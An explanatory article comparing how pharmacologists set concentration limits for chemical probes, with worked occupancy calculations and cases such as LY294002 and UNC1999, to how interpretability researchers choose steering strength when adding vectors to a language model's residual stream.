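# Concentration limits for chemical probes and steering strength in language models

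## Chemical probes and steering vectors as experimental tools

A chemical probe is a small molecule that biologists use to find out what a particular protein does in a living cell. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, either to change what the model writes or to find out what some part of that state is for. In both kinds of experiment, researchers disturb one component of a complicated system and observe how the system responds. They choose the strength of the disturbance by setting the probe's concentration or the vector's multiplier. If that setting is high enough, the disturbance spreads well beyond the component under study, and even impressive results can carry little information about that component.

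### Proteins, targets and probes

Proteins speed up chemical reactions in cells, carry signals and switch genes on and off. The human genome holds roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. Licciardello and Workman (2022) point out in *The era of high-quality chemical probes* that biologists understand the function of most of them poorly or not at all. Many proteins have pockets where the cell's own small molecules bind. An enzyme holds the molecule it is about to alter in such a pocket. A synthetic molecule of the right shape can occupy the same pocket and stop the enzyme from working, or bind in a different pocket and change the enzyme's behaviour. The protein that the researcher wants to affect is the target, and any other protein that the molecule acts on is an off-target. Most probes are inhibitors, which block their target. Some activate it, and a newer class, the degraders, brings the target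 into contact with the cell's disposal machinery, which destroys it.

Biologists can also study a protein by deleting or silencing its gene, but *Donated chemical probes for open science* lists several advantages of using a chemical probe. Genetic methods usually remove the whole protein, act slowly, and disturb the other proteins that were attached to it. A probe acts quickly and leaves the protein in place, and the researcher can vary the amount. Blagg and Workman (2017), in *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology*, describe a case where leaving the protein in place mattered. The protein SMARCA2 has one part that burns cellular fuel to rearrange packed DNA and another, the bromodomain, that recognises chemical marks on the packing. Certain tumour cells stopped growing when researchers removed the whole protein, but kept growing when a probe called PFI-3 blocked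 only the bromodomain. Together with experiments on mutant versions of the protein, this showed that the tumours depended on the fuel-burning part, which deletion alone could not have shown.

To qualify as a chemical probe, a molecule that blocks a protein must be both potent and selective. Potency measures how little of the compound is needed to produce an effect, and selectivity measures how much more strongly it acts on its target than on anything else at a given dose. A compound can easily be potent without being selective. Blagg and Workman advise researchers to expect most small molecules to bind several proteins in a cell until someone shows otherwise.

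Many compounds sold or published as probes began as screening hits, molecules that gave a signal when a laboratory tested a large chemical library. In *A conversation on using chemical probes to study protein function* (2022), Cheryl Arrowsmith and Paul Workman describe a hit as a starting point that several chemists and biologists typically need two or three years to develop into a good probe. Some hits have worse problems than poor selectivity. They react with proteins indiscriminately, clump into particles that soak up proteins, or interfere with the instrument's reading. In *Systematic literature review reveals suboptimal use of chemical probes* (2023), Sterling, Baker and colleagues therefore reserve "chemical probe" for well-characterised molecules and use "inhibitor" and "ligand" for compounds that act on a known protein but have not been characterised well enough.

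A medicine can also fail the test for a chemical probe. A drug has to help a patient at an acceptable risk, and if it also affects a second protein, that may do no harm or may even be part of why it works. Drug developers therefore check it mainly against proteins whose disturbance would injure the patient, such as an ion channel that keeps the heart's rhythm. Probe developers check against proteins whose disturbance would confuse the experiment, above all the target's close relatives. Licciardello and Workman give the example of silmitasertib, a compound in clinical trials against cancer. It blocks CK2, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins), along with other kinases. A much more selective CK2 probe slowed the growth of only a limited number of cancer cell lines, which casts doubt on whether cancers in general need CK2 and whether silmitasertib works by blocking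 it.

### The residual stream and how steering changes it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector that it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that a running total travels up the stack, and this running total is the residual stream. If h is a token's vector on arrival at a layer, then the layer performs two additions:

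h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

The attention step brings in information from other tokens, the feed-forward step processes each token separately, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before either step uses it. After the last layer, the model normalises the total once more, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to the stream, anything a researcher inserts at a middle layer remains in the final sum unless later updates cancel it.

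An activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. Researchers commonly assume that models represent a concept, such as cheerfulness or deceit, as a direction in the space of possible activations. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, finding a concept's direction gives researchers a way to study and manipulate that concept within the model.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, found directions by plain subtraction. They ran a model on the word "Love" and again on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and took the difference. They then gave the model the opening "I hate you because" and added a multiple of the difference to the stream. Without the addition the model had continued with an insult; with it, the continuation was a declaration of love. A single pair of prompts differs in many accidental ways,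 however, and later researchers mostly average over many texts. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate the method with code safety. Take one set of safe prompts and one set of malicious prompts, average the activations within each set to get μ₊ and μ₋, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The result is a difference-of-means vector. Averaging removes what varies from text to text and keeps every consistent difference between the sets, which should include the concept but can include others. Xu and Sun (2026) found this problem in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. An instruction to reason as a Kantian differs from a neutral one both in requesting an ethical theory and in specifying Kant's, and a vector built from the contrast includes both differences. In their experiments the first difference dominated,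 so "Kantian" and "utilitarian" vectors changed the answers in much the same way.

A second method does not start from a chosen concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions taken from a large stock:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, the d's are directions that the network learns, and the f's measure how much of each direction an activation contains. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one activation. Each direction is a sparse autoencoder feature. To interpret a feature, people read the texts on which its f is large, and many features have a recognisable subject.

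Autoencoder features tend to be narrow. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes attempts to keep a model from learning a single formatting habit, such as using bold type, during training. Tools built on autoencoder features disturbed other formatting habits less than the alternatives did, probably because the autoencoder had split "style" into its parts. They also suppressed formatting less overall.

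Steering itself is one line of arithmetic. With a vector v in hand, from either source, the researcher picks a layer and replaces the activation there:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. At zero nothing changes, a negative value pushes away from the concept, and doubling α doubles the push. The model's weights don't change. In a typical setup, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scales v to length one, adds αv at every token position in a middle layer, and has the model always choose its most likely next token, so that any difference between two runs comes from α rather than chance. Other researchers add the vector only at the end of the prompt and to generated tokens, or leave v at its natural length, so the same α can produce pushes of different sizes in different papers.

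### From a disturbance to a claim about function

Researchers use both chemical probes and steering vectors to infer causation. They perturb X, see Y change, and conclude that X controls Y. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between X and Y, since tumours contain many proteins that do not drive them, and an activation pattern can accompany a behaviour without producing it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, presents steering as one of the most direct ways to separate a feature that influences output from one that merely correlates with it. Turner and colleagues had already argued that steering vectors establish causality, "at least in the limited set of contexts examined".

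The inference holds only if the perturbation affects Y solely through X, a condition Xu and Sun take from the philosopher James Woodward. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it also changes another cause of the outcome. No existing probe or steering vector strictly meets this condition, but researchers can ask that the perturbation affect little besides X, and in particular nothing else that could plausibly produce Y.

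This does not require Y to be the only thing that changes. Blagg and Workman note that even a perfectly selective probe may have effects throughout the cell if its target sits where several pathways meet. Those effects all run through X, so they are findings about X. The problem is effects that bypass X, and in a language model the two kinds are hard to tell apart. Suppose that a vector for joy also fills the output with exclamation marks. The model may write that way when its text is joyful, or the joyful texts used to make the vector may have contained more exclamation marks. The output looks the same either way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that very many geometrically different vectors produce equivalent behaviour, so behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a vector represents.

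Even a good chemical probe stops being selective when the dose is too high. Blagg and Workman complain that laboratories still commonly raise a compound's concentration until the cancer cells die, then attribute the deaths to the intended target. At higher concentrations, the compound binds to more proteins, including some that the cell needs to survive.

Experiments on MELK, an enzyme that many breast tumours make in unusual amounts, show how this misleads. In *MELK is not necessary for the proliferation of basal-like breast cancer cells*, Huang, Seo and colleagues (2017) treated breast cancer cells with selective MELK inhibitors, which slowed growth only at concentrations far above those that block the enzyme in a test tube. When they deleted the MELK gene, the cells grew normally and the inhibitors slowed them just as much as before, so the inhibitors must have been acting on something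 else. An older inhibitor, OTSSP167, stopped cells at low concentrations, but *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* reports that it worked equally well in cells with a mutated MELK gene. OTSSP167 hits many kinases, and a low dose protects an experiment only if the compound is selective.

Steering too strongly causes a more obvious failure than steering too weakly. If someone asks a model for a soup recipe while steering it towards joy, a modest strength produces a cheerful recipe, but an extreme strength makes the model print "happiness" over and over instead of a recipe. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that as α grows, αv outweighs everything else in the stream, so the prompt stops affecting the output and a handful of tokens take nearly all the probability. With a joy vector, those tokens included "happiness", "joyful" and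 "laughter". A researcher who counted joyful words would record this output as a success, which is a real hazard because software usually does the counting. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls such output degenerate and warns that automated classifiers may score it as successful steering. The repeated word is evidence of which tokens the vector favours when it dominates the stream, but very poor evidence of what the joy direction does when the model is answering a question.

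### Two literatures and a shared vocabulary

Research on chemical probes and research on steering developed separately. Systematic testing of probe selectivity dates to 2000, when Philip Cohen's group in Dundee showed that inhibitors then commonly used often hit kinases other than the intended one. Steering grew out of arithmetic on word vectors and work on image generators, in which shifting an internal vector made a face smile. *Reproducibility of science* notes that pharmacologists are familiar with good probes causing off-target effects when the concentration is too high. Steering researchers treated the similar problem in their field as a tuning nuisance, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues still describe the choice of steering strength, α, as largely heuristic.

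Steering researchers have, however, borrowed terms from pharmacology. Turner and colleagues wrote of "off-target" tasks, and *Genesis Steering* (2026) calls the strength a dose and plots dose-response curves. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, borrows the most terms, including potency, efficacy and the EC50, the dose that produces half of the maximum effect. The borrowing looks recent and informal. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, for example, explains its dose-response curves with a footnote to Wikipedia.

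In pharmacology, an "off-target" is a second protein that a compound binds, causing unintended effects. In steering papers, the term more often refers to the unintended effects themselves. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), for example, scores as "off-target" any change in a steered X-ray report other than the intended one. Some of those changes may come through the intended feature and others through different routes, but a score of the finished report does not distinguish between them. Pharmacologists, by contrast, can usually measure in vitro whether a compound binds to a suspected off-target protein.

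## Why a selective compound loses selectivity as concentration rises

Pharmacologists usually report how tightly a compound binds to a protein as a dissociation constant, or Kd, which is the concentration at which the compound occupies half of the copies of the protein. A lower Kd means tighter binding, so a selective compound has a lower Kd for its target than for other proteins. The Kd values for the target and an off-target are enough to estimate how much of each protein the compound will occupy at any concentration.

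### The occupancy formula

In the simplest kind of binding, a molecule of the compound meets a free copy of the protein, stays attached for a while and falls off again. Let C be the concentration of free compound, P that of free protein, and B that of protein with the compound attached. New pairs form at a rate k₁PC and existing pairs break up at a rate k₂B, where k₁ and k₂ are constants for that compound and protein. At equilibrium the two rates are equal:

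k₁PC = k₂B

The ratio k₂/k₁ is the dissociation constant, so B = PC/Kd. Occupancy is the bound share of all the protein:

occupancy = B / (P + B) = C / (C + Kd)

When C equals Kd this comes to one half, in line with the definition.

The derivation assumes that binding is reversible and has reached equilibrium, that each copy of the protein has a single binding site, and that nothing else competes for that site. C includes only free compound. In a test tube, biochemists can keep the free amount close to the total they added by using far more compound than protein, so that binding removes very little of it.

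Suppose a compound has a Kd of 10 nanomolar (nM) for its target and 300 nM for an off-target. It is then 30-fold selective, roughly the minimum that experts ask of a probe among its target's relatives. A micromolar (μM) is 1,000 nM, and the formula gives these occupancies:

| Concentration | Target occupancy | Off-target occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nM | 50% | 3% |
| 100 nM | 91% | 25% |
| 1 μM | 99% | 77% |
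| 10 μM | 99.9% | 97% |

The compound's affinity for the target is 30 times its affinity for the off-target in every row, but by the lower rows the target has almost no empty sites left. Going from 100 nM to 1 μM raises occupancy by 8 percentage points on the target and 52 on the off-target. The next tenfold increase adds less than 1 point on the target and 20 on the off-target. The gap in occupancy is widest at the geometric mean of the two constants, about 55 nM, where the compound occupies 85% of the target and 15% of the off-target.

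A researcher may still have good reason to want the last few per cent of occupancy, because some enzymes have so much spare capacity that the cell shows no change until nearly every copy is blocked. Raising occupancy from 91% to 99% cuts the working copies from 9% to 1%, which can be enough to produce that change. For such a target, a 30-fold selective compound may have no suitable concentration, because the 1 μM needed to silence the target also occupies three-quarters of the off-target. A compound with 1,000-fold selectivity would occupy only 9% of the off-target at the same concentration.

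### How many off-targets there are

A cell contains thousands of possible off-targets, not just the one in the example. Chemists usually test a new compound against the target's relatives, reasonably assuming that similar proteins have similar pockets. Blagg and Workman list cases where this was not enough. Of 226 kinase inhibitors that had reached the clinic, 29 also bound ferrochelatase, an enzyme that is not a kinase, at concentrations around or below 1 μM. Suppliers sell TG10129 as a selective inhibitor of the kinase JAK2. It halves JAK2's activity at 6 nM, but it also halves the activity of the kinases RET and FLT3 at 17 and 25 nM, and blocks half of the binding of BRD4, a protein from an unrelated family, at 130 nM. If we treat these figures as rough dissociation constants, 1 μM of the compound would occupy at least 88% of each of the four proteins.

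Broader surveys suggest that such compounds are common, at least among medicines. Blagg and Workman cite a study that tested 392 oral drugs on an average of about seven proteins each. More than half of the drugs inhibited two or more proteins at concentrations below 1 μM. Four pharmaceutical companies pooled their tests of marketed drugs at 10 μM, near the top of the range that researchers use on cells. About 30% of the drugs produced more than 50% inhibition in over 5% of the proteins tested. These proteins were linked to side effects, so the figure may not apply to proteins in general.

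No laboratory can test every compound on every human protein, but a computer can predict their interactions. Zhou, Gao and Skolnick (2015), in *Comprehensive prediction of drug-protein interactions and side effects for the human proteome*, screened 5,639 approved and experimental drugs against structural models of nearly all human proteins. They predicted an average of 329 protein targets per drug. The median of 38 better describes an ordinary drug, because a minority of extremely promiscuous drugs raises the average.

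Both numbers count predicted targets, not confirmed ones. Zhou and colleagues expect about 70% of their predictions to be false positives, and in tests their method found only about 27% of known drug-protein pairs. The method also infers binding from resemblance to known pairs, without estimating a Kd, so some of the predicted proteins may bind the drug only at concentrations that nobody would use. The predictions make it plausible that most drugs have many partners, but researchers can't use them to determine which ones a drug will bind at a particular dose.

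### From the test tube to the cell

Potency in a test tube is a poor guide to the right concentration in a cell, partly because the cell's own molecules compete for the same pocket. Most kinase inhibitors sit where the kinase normally holds ATP, the molecule from which it takes phosphate groups, and cells contain a great deal of ATP. If N is the concentration of the natural ligand and Kn is its own dissociation constant, the formula becomes:

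occupancy = C / (C + Kd(1 + N/Kn))

A natural ligand that competes with the compound for the target multiplies the compound's effective Kd by 1 + N/Kn, where N is the ligand's concentration and Kn is its own Kd. If N is 100 times Kn, a compound with a Kd of 10 nM has an effective Kd of about 1 μM, and the researcher needs about 100 times as much of it for the same occupancy.

Competition from natural ligands can also reduce or reverse a compound's selectivity. Suppose the target in the earlier example is a kinase and the off-target does not bind ATP. In a cell, ATP competes with the compound for the target and raises the target's apparent Kd to 1 μM, while the off-target's Kd stays at 300 nM. A compound that preferred its target by 30 to 1 in the test tube now binds the off-target about three times more tightly. Real cases are seldom this extreme, but selectivity measured without the natural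 ligands may not hold in a cell.

A compound also has to get into the cell. GSK-J1 blocks the KDM6 enzymes, which remove certain methyl marks from histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. It needs an acid group to bind to these enzymes, but the charge on that group keeps it out of cells. Chemists therefore made GSK-J4, an ester of GSK-J1 that can cross the cell membrane. Enzymes inside the cell then cut the ester and release GSK-J1. Blagg and Workman report that GSK-J4 increased the methyl marks in treated cells, as a KDM6 inhibitor should, whereas GSK-J1 and an inactive ester of similar structure did not.

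The concentration of GSK-J4 in the dish is therefore a poor guide to the concentration of GSK-J1 at the enzyme, which depends on how much GSK-J4 enters the cell and how fast the cell converts it. Expert sources also give different guidance. Sterling and colleagues note that the Chemical Probes Portal, a website where specialists rate probes, recommends up to 5 μM, while the Structural Genomics Consortium, a research organisation that distributes probes, lists 9 μM as the concentration that gives half the maximum effect in macrophages, a type of immune cell.

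Protein levels also affect occupancy. If a cell contains 100 nM of a target with a Kd of 10 nM, and 100 nM of compound enters in total, the target binds most of it. Only 27 nM stays free, and occupancy is 73% instead of the 91% in the table. Proteins in the growth medium can also bind the compound before it reaches the cell. For animal experiments, *A conversation on using chemical probes to study protein function* recommends measuring the free concentration in blood plasma, and criticizes researchers for often failing to measure or report it.

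An inhibitor may take longer to reach binding equilibrium than the experiment lasts. *Studying epigenetic complexes and their inhibitors with the proteomics toolbox* (Weigt, Hopf and Médard, 2016) describes tests on HDACs, enzymes that remove acetyl groups from histones and usually work as parts of large protein complexes. Hydroxamate inhibitors reached equilibrium within seconds, while aminobenzamides took minutes with one complex and hours with most of the others. The aminobenzamides could not reach HDAC1 and HDAC2 in the Sin3 complex. A test on the purified enzyme would have missed this, and someone who saw no effect in cells might have tried a higher dose, which would have increased off-target binding without inhibiting the inaccessible enzyme.

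The Kd measured in a test tube is therefore only a starting point. Arrowsmith and Workman want researchers to show that a compound binds and modulates its target inside living cells, at a concentration that makes sense given its in vitro potency.

### Aggregation, reactivity and assay interference

The occupancy formula describes a compound that binds to a pocket in a protein. Some compounds disturb proteins without binding to any particular pocket, and others only appear to disturb them.

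Greasy molecules tend to escape from water. Blagg and Workman explain that at high concentrations in laboratory buffers, they commonly gather into particles resembling micelles, the tiny clusters that soap forms. Chemists call this colloidal aggregation. The particles act on many proteins in ways that don't depend on the shape of the single molecule.

Aggregation begins at a threshold concentration, whereas ordinary binding increases gradually, with occupancy going from 10% to 90% over an 81-fold increase in concentration. Below the threshold the molecules stay dissolved individually, and above it most of any further compound goes into particles. A compound can therefore look harmless at one dose and inhibit almost everything at a dose a few times higher. The threshold differs between compounds and shifts with the salts and proteins in the solution, so there is no single safe limit. An unusually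 steep dose-response curve is a warning sign. Biochemists can also add a little detergent, which usually breaks up the particles. If the inhibition disappears, aggregation is the likely cause.

Researchers can mistakenly assign a target to such a compound, as they did with apoptozole. They reported that it bound strongly to HSP70, a protein that helps other proteins fold, but later biochemical and biophysical tests found no such binding. Apoptozole partitions into fat over water by a factor of more than ten million, and Blagg and Workman describe work showing that it clumps in water and that the clumps stick to HSP70 non-specifically.

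Chemically reactive compounds bond permanently with whatever proteins they contact, so the simple formula does not apply. While the compound is in excess, the altered share of a protein is roughly 1 − e^(−kCt), where k measures how readily the two react, C is the compound's concentration and t is the exposure time. Halving the concentration and doubling the time therefore alters the same share, and a modest concentration may do as much harm over two days as a high one does in an hour.

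The best-known example is iniparib, which its developers thought inhibited PARP, an enzyme that helps cells repair DNA. It failed in a phase 3 breast cancer trial after more than 2,500 patients had received it. Cells convert iniparib into a highly reactive product that attaches to the amino acid cysteine in many proteins. Arrowsmith and Workman recall that the failure cast doubt on PARP as a target for a time, although real PARP inhibitors later proved valuable and won approval.

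Some good probes and drugs also form permanent bonds by design. They first bind reversibly in the target's pocket, then react with a nearby part of the protein. The first step provides the selectivity, which can be lost at high concentrations. Ibrutinib, a cancer drug, works this way on the kinase BTK. *Exploring 2-Sulfonylpyrimidine Warheads as Acrylamide Surrogates for Targeted Covalent Inhibition* reports that Buhimschi, Crews and colleagues tested ibrutinib at 1 μM, far more than it needs to block BTK, and found that it inhibited 39 of 468 human kinases by at least 90%. Thirty-six of these, including BTK, came from the same broad family, so testing close relatives of BTK would have revealed most of the off-target inhibition.

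A much higher dose gives results that are hard to interpret. In *Proteome-Wide Monitoring of Drug Action in Living Cells*, researchers treated leukaemia cells with 25 μM ibrutinib for an hour and measured how stable each protein was, since binding often makes a protein more or less stable. The stability of 186 proteins changed, including BTK, whose measured value rose by only 13%. Many of the 186 probably did not bind the drug and changed only because proteins upstream of them did, so they can't all be counted as off-targets. Even so, it would be hard to identify BTK as the drug's intended target from the response at this dose.

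Assay interference changes the measurement without affecting the protein. Many assays measure activity through light, so a compound that fluoresces at the wrong wavelength can shift the reading without binding to anything. Licciardello and Workman distinguish such artefacts from aggregation and reactivity, which do alter proteins. Software can flag structures with a record of interference, but Blagg and Workman warn that it sometimes flags sound compounds. They recommend repeating the measurement with an assay that works on a different principle. A second light-based assay could easily repeat the first one's error.

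### LY294002: a misread inhibitor

LY294002 is an ordinary reversible inhibitor that misled biologists because it also binds to a second family of proteins. Its intended target is PI3K, a family of enzymes that pass on signals for cells to grow and survive. It was the best tool available for studying PI3K when chemists described it in 1994, and Blagg and Workman report that 30,000 publications have used it. It binds PI3K weakly, with a binding constant they give as 1.6 μM, so researchers apply it at tens of micromolar.

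There were early signs that LY294002 may act on targets other than PI3K. LY303511, a nearly identical compound that does not inhibit PI3K, had similar effects on cells in a number of studies. Gharbi and colleagues (2007), in *Exploring the specificity of the PI3K family inhibitor LY294002*, attached a relative of LY294002 to beads and used them to pull proteins out of cell extracts. The beads bound PI3K and related kinases, along with several proteins that seemed unrelated to the family.

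Dittmann, Werner and colleagues (2014), in *The commonly used PI3-kinase probe LY294002 is an inhibitor of BET bromodomains*, identified the proteins most likely to explain the shared effects. They attached LY294002 to one set of beads and LY303511 to another, then compared the proteins each set bound in extracts from human leukaemia cells. PI3K and a few other kinases bound only to LY294002. The most abundant proteins on both sets were the BET proteins BRD2, BRD3 and BRD4, which recognise acetyl marks on histones through their bromodomains and help control which genes are active.

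Weigt and colleagues measured the binding by adding increasing concentrations of free compound, which competes with the beads for each protein. They report that LY294002 and LY303511 displaced the BET proteins from the beads about equally well, with apparent binding constants around 1 μM, only two to four times those for PI3K. ATP did not displace BRD4 from the beads, but a known BET inhibitor did, which indicated that binding occurs in the bromodomain, and X-ray crystallography confirmed this. LY303511 also reduced inflammation and cell growth much as BET inhibitors do, according to the abstract reproduced on Proteopedia, an online encyclopedia of molecular structures.

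With these constants, the occupancy formula gives about 98% occupancy of PI3K and 95% of the BET sites at 20 μM LY294002. A careful user could do only a little better by lowering the dose. Even at 0.5 μM, where fourfold selectivity separates the two targets most, a third of the BET sites would be occupied and a third of PI3K would still be active. The balance may differ in living cells, because LY294002 competes with ATP for PI3K and with acetylated histones for the BET proteins. The weaker PI3K affinity given by Blagg and Workman would remove the preference, although constants from different assays are only roughly comparable.

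LY294002 does block PI3K, so the evidence does not overturn every result obtained with it. Weigt and colleagues say only that its effects independent of PI3K "most likely" come from the bromodomain proteins. Because LY303511 is so similar to LY294002, comparing the two helps identify which effects depend on PI3K. An effect that LY303511 reproduces probably does not need PI3K, while an effect that only LY294002 produces probably comes from PI3K or one of the few other kinases that it alone binds. Experiments that used only LY294002 cannot separate these effects.

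Biologists still use LY294002, although the Chemical Probes Portal's *LY294002* entry classes it as unsuitable. *Up-regulated autophagy* (2018) calls it a specific inhibitor. The researchers treated rat fat cells with 20, 30 and 50 μM and chose 50 μM because it abolished the PI3K signal. They based that choice on the target alone, but at 50 μM the compound would also have filled about 98% of the BET sites. *The mechanism of the PI3K-AKT-mTOR signaling pathway in renal cell carcinoma* (2026), a review, describes kidney cancer cells treated with 20 μM. Signals downstream of PI3K fell, as expected, and the cells also made more of several proteins that restrain immune attack. The review attributes this increase to PI3K. That may be right, but BET proteins also control gene activity, and at 20 μM the compound would have occupied nearly all of their binding sites.

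## How concentration limits are set and how often they are exceeded

Chemists and biologists have agreed on minimum standards a compound must meet to be called a chemical probe, which helps researchers choose compounds. For many probes, they also publish a maximum concentration for use in cells.

### The criteria for a probe

According to the consensus criteria reported by Licciardello and Workman, a chemical probe should have a Kd below 100 nM in tests on the purified protein, or halve the protein's activity at a concentration below 100 nM. It should be more than 30 times as selective for its target as for other proteins in the same family, and its developers should have tested it extensively against proteins outside the family. In cells, it should reach half its maximum effect below 1 μM, with strong evidence that it is acting on the target.

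These numbers came from researchers, not a regulator. Chemists published lists of desirable properties in 2010, and the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) required thresholds of this kind for its own probes against proteins that control gene activity. In 2015, experts from more than 40 organisations published a paper that offered the SGC's thresholds as a working example and announced the Chemical Probes Portal. *A decade of supporting robust scientific discovery* (Kolbington, 2025) describes that paper as a response to biologists who regularly used poor compounds and misused good ones.

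The thresholds leave little margin for a compound that barely meets them. A compound with a Kd of 100 nM for its target and 3 μM for a related protein already binds a quarter of the related protein at 1 μM.

Experts also relax or replace these limits for difficult cases. According to *Chemical probes*, EUbOPEN, a European consortium that develops and shares probes, normally asks for evidence of binding in cells at 1 μM or less. It accepts 10 μM when the target is a shallow surface where two proteins meet, which gives a small molecule little to bind to. It also requires that the compound not poison cells below 10 μM, unless blocking the target is what kills them. In *Expanding Chemical Probe Space*, Hartung, Rudolph and colleagues (2023) argue that the older criteria suit reversible compounds but fit others badly. They propose separate criteria for degraders and for covalent probes, whose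 effect depends on exposure time as well as concentration.

### How the Portal arrives at a maximum

*The Chemical Probes Portal* (Sanfelice, Antolin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site of that name reviews compounds. Anyone can propose a compound. Three specialists, chosen by the staff from a panel of more than 250, assess the published data and award up to four stars, and the Portal endorses compounds with three or more. The Portal also suggests a concentration for experiments in cells. The reviewers comment on this concentration, and the staff can revise it when new findings appear. Above it, the compound may have activities that its entry does not list.

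The usual name for this figure, the recommended in-cell concentration, is misleading because the figure refers to the concentration in the liquid around the cells. Paul Workman, who directs the Portal, confirmed this in a comment on the blog Practical Fragments (2023) after asking Lenka Munoz, who co-wrote the Sterling survey. The concentration inside a cell is hard to measure, and two cell types in the same liquid may contain different amounts of the compound.

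A maximum concentration that works in one cell type may not suit another. The Chemical Probes Portal's *How to use chemical probes* advises researchers to check whether the new cells make similar amounts of the target and of likely off-targets. The target may also sit in a different protein complex that the compound cannot enter, as happened with some HDAC inhibitors. The Portal therefore recommends confirming that the probe reaches its target in the new cells, and says that researchers may have to find the best concentration by experiment.

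### Different limits for UNC1999

Experts can disagree about a probe's maximum concentration even when they have the same data. UNC1999 blocks EZH2, an enzyme that silences genes by attaching methyl groups to a histone, and its close relative EZH1. In a line of human breast cells, UNC1999 halved this methylation at 124 nM. The Chemical Probes Portal recommends up to 400 nM in its entry *UNC1999*. EUbOPEN recommends 1 μM in its entry for the same compound, *EUB0000209b*, and Sterling and colleagues report that the SGC recommends up to 3 μM.

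One of the Portal's reviewers suggests using UNC1999 at two to three times the concentration that halves methylation, or roughly 250 to 370 nM, because at micromolar concentrations it may also bind receptors on the cell surface. The SGC's *UNC1999* page gives binding constants for several off-targets: 65 nM for the sigma-2 receptor, 300 nM for the histamine H3 receptor and 1.5 μM for the transporter that clears noradrenaline. UNC1999 is over 1,000-fold selective among methyltransferases, except against EZH1, but none of these off-targets is a methyltransferase, so testing only other methyltransferases would have missed them.

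The occupancy formula gives a rough estimate of the effect each limit would have. The figures below assume that methylation follows the same simple curve as binding and that the concentration at the off-targets is the same as in the liquid.

| UNC1999 | Fall in methylation | Sigma-2 occupancy | Histamine H3 occupancy | Noradrenaline transporter occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 nM | 76% | 86% | 57% | 21% |
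| 1 μM | 89% | 94% | 77% | 40% |
| 3 μM | 96% | 98% | 91% | 67% |

A researcher studying a gene that stays silent until almost all the methylation is gone might reasonably want to use 3 μM of UNC1999. In cells that lack these receptors, the higher concentration would cause no extra effects through them, and the SGC found that UNC1999 binds the histamine receptor without any functional effect. The SGC had no functional test for sigma-2, however, and UNC1999 occupies most of that receptor even at the lowest of the three limits. If sigma-2 could plausibly cause the effect under study, staying below 400 nM does not rule it out.

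Another reviewer on the Portal notes that UNC1999 takes three days to reduce methylation. A researcher who checked after one day might see little change and raise the dose when the cells only needed more time.

### Evidence that should accompany the dose

Because published limits are estimates, researchers need evidence from their own experiments that the compound is reaching the target. One method is the cellular thermal shift assay, which detects binding by measuring the change in how well the protein withstands heat. Binding alone does not prove that the protein's activity has changed, so researchers also measure something that the protein controls, such as histone methylation for EZH2. Blagg and Workman particularly value a marker that rises with treatment, since a falling marker may only mean that the cells are dying and breaking down many proteins. They also advise caution with any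 result from cancer cells treated above 10–20 μM.

Sterling and colleagues recommend measuring target inhibition in cells relevant to the hypothesis and then using the same concentration throughout the study. Otherwise, researchers can show that a probe inhibits its target at 200 nM and report that cells die at 5 μM, without evidence that inhibiting the target killed them.

Even if a probe binds its target, an off-target may have caused the effect. To test for this, researchers use an inactive control, which ideally is inactive on the target but still binds all the probe's off-targets. UNC2400, the control for UNC1999, has added methyl groups that make it over 1,000 times less potent on EZH2. In the SGC's experiments, eight days of UNC1999 killed a cell line with a mutant EZH2, but UNC2400 did not. The simplest explanation is that the cells needed EZH2 to survive.

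Alternatively, the methyl groups may also have stopped UNC2400 from binding whichever off-target was killing the cells. Inactive controls in general have this weakness. Most differ from their probe by a single heavy (non-hydrogen) atom, and Sterling and colleagues warn that even this small change can remove activity against 80% of the probe's targets. That figure is the worst case among four probes compared with their controls, but the problem is probably common. Crystal structures of 90 pairs of unrelated proteins, each pair binding the same drug-like molecule, suggest that a methyl group placed to block binding to one protein would also block binding to the other about half the time.

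A control that reproduces the probe's effect is therefore more informative than one that does not. LY303511 was useful in this way because its effects on cells had to come from something other than PI3K. Even this inference depends on the control being inactive against the target. *A covalent chemical probe for Chikungunya nsP2 cysteine protease* (2025) describes a compound that chemists had proposed as the control for a viral enzyme inhibitor. At 1 μM it strongly suppressed the virus in cells, possibly because it broke down into the active inhibitor. Anyone relying on it might have concluded that the enzyme did not matter. The replacement control keeps the protein-reactive group, as the criteria for covalent probes require, so that it can still react with the same off-targets.

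Researchers can also use an orthogonal probe, which acts on the same target but has a different structure. The Chemical Probes Portal's *Controls for chemical probes* says that such a compound is likely, though not guaranteed, to have different off-targets. If both probes produce the same effect, their shared target is more likely to be the cause. Everolimus and temsirolimus are derivatives of rapamycin, so neither can serve as an orthogonal probe to it. For some targets, researchers have no inactive control and must rely on an orthogonal probe instead. A-366 and UNC0642, for example, are structurally different inhibitors of the methyltransferases G9a and GLP. In *A chemical biology toolbox to study protein methyltransferases and epigenetic signaling* (2019), Scheer, Ackloo and colleagues list no inactive control for either inhibitor and recommend using each to check the other.

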